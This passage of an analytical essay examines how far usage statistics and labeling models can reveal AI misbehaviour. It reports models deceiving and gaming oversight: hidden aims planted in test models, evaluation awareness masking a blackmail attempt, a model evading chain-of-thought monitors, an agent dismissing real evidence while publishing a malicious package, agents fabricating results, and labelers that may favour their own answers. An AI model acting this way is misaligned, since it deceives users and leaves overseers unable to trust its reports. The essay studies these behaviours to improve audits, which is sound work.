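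Random sampling error in that figure is only about 0.004 percentage points either way. The labeler's errors could be much larger, and the validation was too small to measure them. One person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched 74.29% of them exactly and was within one level on 96.29%. A moderate conversation rated "severe" is still within one level, but it adds to the published rate of severe cases. If 6,000 conversations were truly moderate and Opus rated a tenth of them severe, those 600 errors would make up more than half of the conversations labeled severe.

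The screening step reduces false positives, because a conversation is counted as severe only if the screening model passes it on and Opus then rates it severe. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of all 1.5 million conversations severe, there would be about 15,000 false cases. If it wrongly rated 1% of only the screened conversations severe, there would be about 1,100, still enough to account for nearly all of the 1,140 severe ratings. Even if Opus had made no such error in the 50 validation conversations, a true error rate of up to about 6% would be plausible.

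There is evidence that systematic errors remained in the labels. One of the seven scales measured whether users treated Claude as an authority over them, and it was among the three on which Opus agreed most often with the human rater. Yet when Sharma and colleagues grouped the flagged conversations by the role users gave Claude, users in the second most common group had authority over Claude instead, requiring it to call them "Master" or act as a servant.

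Sharma and colleagues tested the screener on 5,000 other conversations and found that it removed about 12% of those Opus would have rated moderate or severe on any scale. This test doesn't count cases that both models missed. The test conversations, like those in the human validation, came from people who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The screener kept 21.6% of them, nearly three times the share it kept in ordinary traffic, so the models' error rates may also differ between the two kinds of traffic.

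How much these weaknesses matter depends on the conclusion drawn from the 0.076%. If the claim is that severe cases occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, only missed cases could make it wrong, because false positives inflate the measured rate. The true rate is at most m/r, so the claim holds if the two models together caught at least 76% of severe cases. If the screener let 88% through, Opus would have had to recognize about 86% of those. That is plausible, but a validation on 50 conversations can't establish it. If the models caught only half of the severe cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 1.5 in 1,000.

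Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 (0.076%) with severe potential to distort beliefs. That figure could be far too high if many of the flags are false. The study gives good reason to think that severe cases are uncommon but, at that scale, still worth investigating. It doesn't support treating 0.076% as accurate to two significant figures, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as "high-precision estimates".

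*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A Gemini model checked each message for 28 features, such as whether a chatbot claimed to be sentient. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.566. The human raters' kappa with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.613, so part of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the questions.

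Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, because these categories are sensitive. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). Moore and colleagues had set a stricter cutoff for these categories to avoid false alarms, and the messages came from the chats of people who had reported harm. In ordinary traffic, where such messages are presumably much rarer, the same false positive rate would produce a larger share of false flags.

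### Errors that follow a pattern

Auditors often care more about how a rate differs between groups than about the rate itself. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. False positives would cancel out of this difference if the labeler made them equally often in both groups, but if it made more in one, the measured rates could differ even when the true rates were the same.

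*“You” Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports an error of this kind in labels for comments on news articles. Human raters had already judged whether each of 1.25 million comments was toxic, and Yue and Vance compared the majority verdict with labels from Claude Haiku 5.5. Among comments that most raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku apparently treated direct address as a sign of hostility.

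People say "you" more often when they reply to each other, so this error distorted a finding about how discussions develop. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each further level of replies in the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points in Haiku's. Yue and Vance tested this explanation on a subset of the comments by rewriting "you" in the third person, which removed two-thirds of the false rise.

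The standard correction for the labeler's error rates made the result worse, increasing the false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose Claude abandons correct answers in 2% of both short and long conversations, and each kind makes up half the sample. A labeler catches 80% of these cases, but it wrongly flags 1% of the other short conversations and 5% of the other long ones. The measured rates are about 2.6% and 6.5%, so Claude seems to abandon correct answers more often in long conversations.

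A developer that had validated the labeler on the whole sample would know only its average false positive rate, 3%. With that figure, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives −0.5% for short conversations and 4.5% for long ones. The average is now correct at 2%, but the false gap has grown from 3.9 to 5.1 percentage points. Subtracting the same f from both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and dividing by r − f, which is less than 1, enlarges it. To remove the gap, the developer would have to measure the false positive rate separately for short and long conversations.

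High agreement with human raters doesn't rule out such errors either. Yue and Vance prove that a labeler with a kappa of 0.9, far above the agreement among Moore and colleagues' human raters, could still produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. When Yue and Vance had seven language models flag as many comments as the human raters did, the two models that agreed best with the humans distorted the trend most.

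Yue and Vance did not find the same bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so there is no evidence that the word "you" distorts Clio's results. But a labeler might still mistake distress and requests for reassurance for signs of disempowerment, and both are more common in conversations about relationships than in conversations about software. To explain the whole gap that Sharma and colleagues found, the labeler would have to be wrong in at least 7% of the relationship conversations. Some real difference therefore seems likely, but 50 validation conversations across all subjects can't show how large it is.

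The same uncertainty affects the rise that Sharma and colleagues report in the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, based on feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025. They consider several explanations, including changes in who gives feedback and users becoming more willing to disclose vulnerability. If the labeler rates such disclosures too severely, more of them would raise the measured share even if Claude's conduct stayed the same.

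### Checking a sample by hand

The best response to these problems is to have people read a sample of the conversations, chosen to include enough of each kind of label, and use it to correct the totals.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used 2,977 incident logs from a British police force to estimate how often the police deal with people affected by mental illness, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. They split long logs into segments, and a small language model labeled every segment five times for each problem. The researchers then reviewed 250 segments, including many that the model had flagged or whose labels were uncertain. For each type of label, they calculated how often a reviewer had changed it and applied those rates to all the segments.

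The model's raw labels indicated substance misuse in 12.8% of the logs, but the corrected figure was 5.0% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 6.5%). Correction also lowered the rates for homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%, alcohol dependence from 11.9% to 8.2%, and mental illness from 29.4% to 22.9%. Many errors followed a pattern that a reader could easily spot. The model treated hospital visits as evidence of mental illness and hotel stays as evidence of homelessness, and it confused alcohol with drugs. But correction raised the share of logs with strong evidence of mental illness from 12.1% to 17.1%.

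These estimates are clearly better than the raw ones, but the intervals may still be too narrow. Reviewers saw the model's label when they judged a segment, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They confirmed all 171 of the "no evidence" labels they checked for homelessness. By the rule of three, even a random sample with that result would be compatible with up to about 1.8% of such labels being wrong, which is large next to an estimate of 2.9%. Relins and Birks calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the reviewed segments, which can't produce a missed case if the reviewed set contains none.

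For rarer behaviors, missed cases become the main difficulty. In the first example, reviewers could read all 10,089 flagged conversations and confirm 90 cases. The other ten would be among the nearly 990,000 conversations the labeler had not flagged. If reviewers read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, the labeler could still have missed up to about 990 cases. The true rate could then be anywhere between 0.9 and about 11 in 10,000.

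Analysts can narrow the range of plausible rates by reading more of the conversations most likely to contain a case. At Pinterest, a separate model gives each post a risk score, and the system samples high-scoring posts more often. It then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post with a 1 in 10 chance counts as 10 posts. Poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. According to Dobi and colleagues, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't check their accuracy.

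Yue and Vance apply the same principle to patterns. They use a language model's scores to choose which comments people label, then use those human labels to correct the model's predictions. In simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to reject Haiku's false finding that toxicity rises with each level of replies.

An audit of the disempowerment study could use a similar design. If reviewers read 400 of the roughly 1,140 conversations rated severe, they could estimate the share of correct ratings to within about five percentage points. If they confirmed 62%, as Moore and colleagues did for violent thoughts, the correctly rated conversations would make up about 0.047% of all conversations. To support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are severe, reviewers would also need to look for missed cases. If they read about 5,200 of the conversations that the screener had removed and found no severe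 case, those conversations could add at most about 0.053 percentage points, bringing the total to 0.1%. They would also need to read some of the conversations that Opus had rated below severe.

A small team could read that many conversations in a few months, but it would need permission. Sharma and colleagues state that nobody viewed user data without permission, and they validated their labels on feedback data. A developer could instead ask a random sample of users to let reviewers read one conversation each. But the users who refuse may be the ones whose conversations the labeler gets wrong most often.

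## Intentions and internal states that transcripts do not settle

If every user gave permission and reviewers read and labeled all the sampled conversations without a mistake, they would know exactly how often Claude abandoned a correct answer in that sample. But they could still be wrong about what Marta wanted and what Claude would have done if she had claimed to be a lawyer.

Four things behind her transcript are easy to confuse. Marta's purpose may have been to get a letter she needed, or to check whether Claude would give in. Claude's disposition is what it would do in other situations, such as when a landlord asks about the same lease. Its internal representations are patterns of numerical activity in its network, which might still encode the correct reading of the lease while Claude writes its apology. Its stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that many models write before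 they answer. Reviewers can read the stated reasoning if the developer logs it, but they have to infer the rest.

### What users want

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio "cannot definitively determine user intentions behind a request", and they class this as a fundamental limitation of its design rather than a flaw in the current version. Clio may also miss misuse that people spread across requests to different models.

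Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude how to tell from the street whether a house is empty. Some are checking on elderly neighbors, some are writing crime novels, and some may be burglars. Burglars have no reason to reveal their plans, so their conversations look like the rest. A cluster called "Identify signs that a house is unoccupied" would be accurate and correctly sized whether it contained no burglars or a hundred. Clio also can't check what people did next, because it analyzes only conversations.

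Evidence of purpose usually has to come from outside the transcripts. In the search-spam case, staff had to investigate the accounts, which a research run doesn't allow. Tamkin and colleagues also recommend user surveys, though these would work better for people who ask about dream interpretation than for people who ask about burglary, who may hide their purpose.

Purpose can be even harder to judge when software writes the requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude rated each one from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and the system grouped similar actions into clusters. One of the riskiest clusters was "Implement API key exfiltration backdoors disguised as legitimate development features", which averaged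 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy.

Taken literally, that cluster describes agents building hidden ways to steal login keys. But Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, and several of the highest-risk clusters looked like security tests. The ratings didn't distinguish real actions from tests. A cluster of 500 calls that copied keys out of a system could have the same name, size and average risk whether all 500 were tests or ten were real thefts.

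Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it analyzed actions "in isolation". Claude received the standing instructions and conversation history that came with each call, but these did not show whether a financial trade went through or whether a person reviewed the result in the customer's own software. A harmless-looking call could also have been one step in a harmful sequence.

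These gaps also affect the reassuring figures. Claude judged that 73% of the calls involved a human in some way. But in manual checks it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats such estimates as upper bounds.

In the study, Anthropic also draws a conclusion about Claude's internal state from a count of its actions. In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can gauge its own uncertainty to some extent, but adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments and that product features may affect the count. A program that always asked one question for every ten files would produce a similar pattern without gauging its uncertainty.

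### Two models with the same log

Transcripts do not settle what aims a model has. An aim here means a stable tendency to steer outcomes in some direction, such as toward one company's products.

1. Published usage statistics depend only on logged text.
2. Two models with different aims can produce the same text in all the situations that occurred.
3. Therefore, no statistic computed from that text can tell the two models apart.

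The conclusion follows from the premises. Let T be the log and g any procedure that turns a log into statistics, including one that adds random noise. If models A and B produce each possible log with the same probability, then for every possible result s,

Pr[g(T) = s | A] = Pr[g(T) = s | B].

An auditor who sees the summary s learns nothing about which model produced it. Neither does a person who reads all the transcripts T, because reading is also a procedure applied to T. The limit therefore comes from the transcripts themselves, and clustering and thresholds can only discard more information.

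Experiments directly support the second premise for momentary internal states. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes one in which researchers told Claude to copy out a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, or while working out 3² − 2. Inside the network, they found "orange" and "fruits" in the first case, and "nine" followed by "seven" in the second. The output was the copied sentence both times, so nobody could have recovered that difference from the text.

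An aim is harder to hide than a passing thought because it eventually has to affect behavior, and a large sample may include situations that bring it out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) discusses a model that Marks and colleagues trained in 2025 to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The model had learned that these programs gave higher scores to answers with certain features, such as chocolate in recipes, and it tried to supply those features while concealing why.

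Suppose a newly released model aims to add chocolate to the recipes it writes. One banana bread with chocolate would not make anyone suspicious, but if the share of recipes containing chocolate rose from 10% to 40% after the release, a tally of a few hundred recipes would reveal the increase. An aggregate could therefore detect an effect of the aim that no single transcript shows, provided somebody thought to count ingredients. It still wouldn't identify the aim, since a training set with many dessert recipes could have the same effect.

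Other aims would barely show in ordinary traffic. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One is flattery, which appears in ordinary replies, so a tally might catch it. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. A third is planting hidden messages, but only when the model judges that it is producing artificial training data. In a sample of conversations about leases and recipes, a model with either of the last two behaviors could write much the same text as a model without it.

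So the second premise is strictly true only for aims whose triggers never occurred in the traffic. For any other aim, the argument depends on how often the aim shows up in the transcripts.

The first premise describes current practice, which could change. A developer can log a model's stated reasoning as well as its answers. Because the developer also has the model, it can run a stored transcript back through the network and recompute the internal activity. The argument would not apply to statistics about that activity, since two models can produce the same text with different internal activity.

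### What a clean sample is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the aim would show in one of every ten million conversations. A perfect labeler checks one million conversations and finds nothing. If the model has the aim, the chance of that result is about 90.5%. If it doesn't, the chance is 100%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden aim is now

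(0.1 × 0.905) / (0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.1%.

A million clean conversations have lowered the auditor's suspicion by less than one percentage point. The table shows how much this drop depends on how often the aim is visible in a conversation, starting from 10% suspicion each time.

| How often the aim shows | Probability after 1 million clean conversations | Probability after 100 million |
|---|---|---|
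| 1 in 100,000 conversations | 0.0005% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.9% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.1% | 0.0005% |
| Never in this traffic | 10% | 10% |

In practice, the auditor doesn't know how often the aim would show. Suppose the auditor splits the initial 10% probability equally among an aim that shows once in 100,000 conversations, one that shows once in ten million, and one that never shows in this traffic. After a million clean conversations, the total falls to about 6.6%. Nearly all of the drop comes from ruling out the most visible aim, and more than half of the remaining probability is on the aim that never shows.

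Finding a case wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model without the aim might produce the same text by ordinary error, say once in 100 million conversations. If the labeler found at least one case in a sample of a million conversations, the probability of a hidden aim would rise from 10% to about 52%. That would justify an investigation, but the investigators would need another kind of evidence to reach a conclusion.

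### Stated reasoning as evidence

Stated reasoning is the easiest evidence to add because the same tools can summarize and count it. If a model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, reviewers can rule out many innocent explanations. The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence, since a model can act on something it hasn't written down.

A stated reason may also differ from the real cause. Before apologizing to Marta, Claude might have written that her cousin's objection was new information and deserved weight. A model that weighs evidence badly could write that sentence, and so could one that had learned in training to agree with people and give respectable reasons for agreeing.

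Reasoning text may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that reading the model's reasoning is a less reliable way to detect misbehavior than it was for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It sometimes evaded monitoring in tests designed to make it do so.

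Those results come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it does this unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. It found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside text that looks unrelated, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, reasoning text is still fairly good evidence about complicated plans, which a model has to write out, but weaker evidence about simple ones.

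In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. The monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehavior. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the flags would fall by half with no improvement in behavior. This explanation is less likely if the flags depended mainly on actions, because an agent that deletes a file leaves a record of it whatever its reasoning contains. To rule it out, OpenAI would have to measure what share of known cases the monitor catches for each model. OpenAI concludes that the results underline the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

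Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped Transformers in Astra, which run text through the same network layers repeatedly so that more of the computation can happen without being written out. Some outside experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque to humans, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. If reasoning did become opaque, an audit that relied on tallies of reasoning text would lose its main source of information about models' aims.

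### Tests that models recognize

Testers can create the situations that are missing from ordinary traffic, but a model may recognize them as tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that test results lose their validity if models behave differently in tests and in real use.

Models' recognition of tests is well documented. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. For each model, the best classifier scored a test prompt higher than an ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model identified tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

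A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests depending on whether they appeared to be observed. It also cites a finding that a model's written remarks about being tested have little effect on what it does.

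Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of the executive's plan to shut it down that day. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", Claude identified the test in only 3% of the new runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

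Claude therefore probably got the perfect score partly because it recognized the test. Recognition was not the only reason, because Claude still declined in the large majority of the altered runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong. The 7% is also not an estimate of how Claude would treat a real executive, because the scenario was still invented and suppressing internal patterns puts the network in an artificial state.

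This awareness is hard to measure. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in their measurements came from which model had written the ordinary transcripts used for comparison, and that this choice could change how models ranked. Prompts that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. An auditor should be cautious about a claim that a new model is less aware of tests than the last one.

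Real conversations largely avoid the problem of a model treating its situation as a test. When Williams and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, it treated them as tests at a rate much closer to its rate in real traffic than its rate on traditional evaluations was. Usage data therefore have a clear advantage for an auditor who wants to know how a model behaves when it takes a situation to be real.

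Replayed conversations are convincing, but they contain only situations that users had already created. Ordinary chat almost never involves giving a model an executive's secrets, control of an email account and an announcement of its own shutdown. Testers can construct this blackmail scenario, but they can't easily make it convincing.

### Searching for a hidden aim

Auditors can also question the model directly, vary their prompts, and use tools that users don't have. Researchers test such methods by planting an aim in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues did this with their reward-pleasing model, comparing teams that could only prompt it with teams that could also inspect its internals. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the hidden aim. In a different exercise, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed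 on tests.

A test with four teams and one model gives little idea of how often an audit would succeed, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an automated investigator, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and the researchers repeated each investigation 16 times.

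The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. How the target models were trained mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

One of the planted behaviors, deferring to users even when they were wrong, was close to Marta's problem. The investigator identified it in 17 of 64 runs using ordinary chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could read long test conversations that another program had already held with the model. Access to such conversations made it worse at identifying a model that withheld information to protect animals, and its successes fell from 60 to 37. It had followed leads from the transcripts instead of exploring on its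 own.

Suppose an audit finds a hidden aim 58% of the time when there is one, and follow-up checks dismiss every wrong guess. If the audit finds nothing, a 10% estimated chance that the model has a hidden aim falls to about 4.5%. At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, it falls to 8.0%. That is still a larger reduction than a million clean conversations would give if the aim appeared in one conversation in ten million.

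The comparison may make audits look more effective than they are. The planted behaviors came from narrow extra training, which may make them easier to find than an aim that arose gradually. The follow-up checks are also harder in practice, because nobody gives a real auditor the right answer at the end. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

Usage statistics could help the investigator form the right hypothesis, which was the step it found hardest. It often failed to do this even when it had relevant evidence. In one case, summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy. A facet that recorded the assistant's tone at the beginning and end of each conversation might have suggested the right hypothesis, which the investigator could then have tested.

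### Reading internal representations

The internal findings of Gurnee and colleagues come from a method they call the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text through a series of layers. At layer ℓ and position t in the text, it holds a list of numbers, h. The researchers calculate how a small change in those numbers would alter the numbers in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer:

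J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

They read a particular moment by multiplying h by this matrix and applying the model's normal output step, which converts the result into a ranked list of words. On average across contexts, the activity would make the model more likely to produce these words now or later, but they need not appear in the reply.

The method revealed differences even where the text looked ordinary. The question "What is 17 times 23?" gave the reward-pleasing model no opportunity to add chocolate, yet "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-ranked words at the start of its replies to neutral questions like this one. Neither word ranked that high on any prompt for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

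In a second test, the researchers gave 40 routine programming requests to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked highly but were essentially absent in the baseline model. The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I", and weaker over the first words of the model's own replies. It didn't appear on requests unrelated to programming.

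These words do not prove an intention. The signal was already substantial after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it practiced cheating in the next stage of training, so some of it may reflect an association with those documents. Gurnee and colleagues also knew which aims to look for. An auditor who didn't might have overlooked "reward" and "bias" in a list that also contained "assistant", "bot" and "prompt".

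The method can also miss aims. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and a well-practiced behavior may not involve the activity it measures. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim it is sufficient for monitoring alignment. Their evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's models, although Anthropic notes that Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some findings on a model with publicly available weights.

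Each reading from the lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so it is practical to use on large samples. A developer could run a million stored transcripts back through the model and count how often "secretly" ranked in the lens's top ten at the start of a reply. The count could differ between two models that had written identical text.

It would also have false positives, like any other label. For example, a request for help with a spy novel might bring up the same word. The developer could run the same transcripts through an earlier model and compare the counts, or check the method on models with known hidden aims. Outsiders would need access to the model's internals, or would have to rely on someone they trusted who had that access.

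### When behavior is enough

For many harms, nobody needs to know the model's intentions or internal states. Bad boiler advice that poisons a tenant does the same harm whatever the model intended. If the model gives such advice once in a million conversations, the developer can estimate the damage, fix the fault and check whether the rate falls. The replay method of Williams and colleagues forecasts rates without any theory of the model's aims. They report that an audit of replayed conversations would also have revealed calculator hacking, then a new form of misbehavior, before GPT-5.1 was released.

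The same reasoning works for some questions about users. If instructions would be dangerous no matter who had them, the model should refuse everyone, and the auditor can count refusals. The reasoning works less well for the question about empty houses, because whether the reply is harmful depends on who reads it. To choose a policy for that question, a developer needs at least a rough idea of how many burglars are asking it, which the transcripts don't provide.

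A model's past behavior is enough to judge it by only while it keeps facing similar situations, and these can change quickly. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that much of it came from product improvements and from users who trusted the tool more and gave it more ambitious work. A rate of unauthorized actions measured in October might not have applied in January, even to the same model.

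The cause of a behavior also matters to anyone who has to fix it. Better handling of long documents should help if Claude gave in to Marta because it lost track of a clause. But if it gave in because training had rewarded agreement, the same improvement might only help it find a more convincing excuse.

A company can reasonably wait to observe a behavior if it could survive the first few cases. If a model drafts its letters, the company can count the bad ones and adjust. But if it plans to let the same model approve large payments without review, it can learn almost nothing about how the model will handle that authority from a million conversations about leases and recipes, and the first bad approval might ruin it. Before giving the model that authority, the company would need evidence from realistic payment tests and from checks on whether the model treated those tests as real.

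## Conflicts of interest when a model and its developer report on themselves

A company deciding whether to let a model approve payments will get most of the published evidence from the model's developer, and a model from the same family will have labeled much of it. In Marta's case, one Claude model abandoned a correct reading of her lease, another would classify whether that was a fault, and Anthropic would decide which totals to publish.

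The labeling model might miss the fault because it misreads leases in the same way, because it judges answers that resemble its own too leniently, or because it has a reason to hide the fault. Each would make the published rate too low, but the evidence for these explanations and the remedies for them differ greatly.

### A judge that makes the same mistakes

Suppose 1% of Claude's answers contain a fault. An independent judge that catches 90% of the faulty answers and raises no false alarms would report a rate of 0.9%. If Claude judged its own answers, it might catch only 20% of the faulty ones and report a rate of 0.2%. This could happen without any bias in its own favor if about 78% of the faults came from false beliefs that Claude holds both when it writes and when it judges, and it missed all of those but caught 90% of the rest.

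Training can make the published rate more misleading. Suppose the developer uses the judge's flags to train the next version, which no longer makes any of the 2,000 mistakes the judge could recognize. The true rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, while the published rate falls from 0.2% to zero.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different errors from the first. Statisticians can estimate the total number of faults from two independent searches by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of faults found in both. If two judges each catch 2,000 of 10,000 faults and their errors are unrelated, both will catch about 400 of the same faults, and 2,000 × 2,000 / 400 gives the correct total of 10,000. Two closely related models might have 1,800 in common. The formula then gives about 2,200, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it had found nearly every fault.

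A judge from another company may not be fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

A model can sometimes recognize on a second reading what it missed the first time. Anthropic (2026) tested this with the break-in in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. During the break-in, the model kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Researchers later showed each tool output, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate instance of Mythos 5. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly treated the evidence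 as real in only 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the separate instances were asked a direct question while the original instance had a task to finish. Even so, it suggests that the model could recognize the evidence and that the earlier part of the transcript had biased its reading.

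A labeler usually gets that transcript too. Anthropic ran new monitors on the incidents to check the model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A labeler that reads Claude's apology to Marta might also accept that her cousin had a point.

A developer could reduce this risk by giving a fresh instance of Claude only the lease and Marta's original question, then comparing its answer with the final answer Marta received. This would catch an answer that Claude abandoned under pressure, but it would not help if Claude misreads such clauses however the question is phrased.

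### Leniency toward its own answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above comparable output from others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the best-known early demonstration. In it, models scored their own summaries of news articles above others that human readers considered equally good. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries nearly three-quarters of the time. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at recognizing their own text, the preference rose or fell with that ability.

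A model judging answers can reasonably prefer its own if they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguished this legitimate preference from harmful bias by using mathematics, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Much of the self-preference among capable models was legitimate, because their answers were correct more often. Harmful bias persisted when the judge's own answer was wrong, and stronger models showed more of it in those cases, although they were wrong less often. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the bias.

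The bias also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine models' ratings with expert human ratings on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models, but not every model did.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studied a task closer to a labeler's, testing whether models notice risky or incorrect actions in programming and other tasks with tools. Models missed more of these actions when they appeared in the model's own earlier turn than when a user presented them in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it had produced the action did not cause the bias. These results are mildly reassuring about Clio, which gives the transcript to a separate labeling call instead of asking Claude to grade itself mid-conversation.

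Self-preference would be most harmful when an auditor compares companies. Suppose 1% of answers from both Claude and a rival model contain faults, and Claude catches 80% of the rival's faults but only 60% of its own. The measured fault rates would be 0.8% for the rival and 0.6% for Claude, so Claude would appear to have a quarter fewer faults even though the two models are equally good.

Anthropic's data offers some evidence against a simple self-serving bias. Anthropic warns that labels of Claude's conduct tend to overstate faults, whereas a labeling model biased toward itself or related models would understate them. This is a good reason not to assume that every published figure errs in Claude's favor. It is weaker evidence about whether the labeling model favors Claude, because the naming prompt slightly favors harmful descriptions, which could outweigh any leniency. Anthropic could separate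 the prompt's effect from the model's by applying the same prompt to Claude's answers and to another model's answers of equal quality.

A judge can also overstate small faults and miss serious ones. Suppose 1% of answers contain a serious fault, and the judge catches 20% of those but wrongly flags 1% of all other answers. The reported rate would be 1.19%, which is higher than the true rate even though the judge missed four out of five real cases.

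### Reasons to shade a summary

To misreport strategically, a model would need an aim that a milder summary would serve. It would also have to recognize which conversations matter to that aim and soften its summaries of them without failing spot checks. It would not need to coordinate with other instances, since copies with the same aim would tend to soften summaries of the same conversations.

Ordinary validation could easily miss a labeler that misreports conversations damaging to the model's reputation. If one conversation in 1,000 is damaging and the labeler misreports every one, its overall accuracy could still be 99.9%. A check of 50 random conversations would have only about a 5% chance of including one of them.

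Models sometimes misreport their own work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done. But an agent that fakes a test result is misreporting a task it was supposed to complete, which does not establish that a model would also slant its summary of someone else's conversation about a lease.

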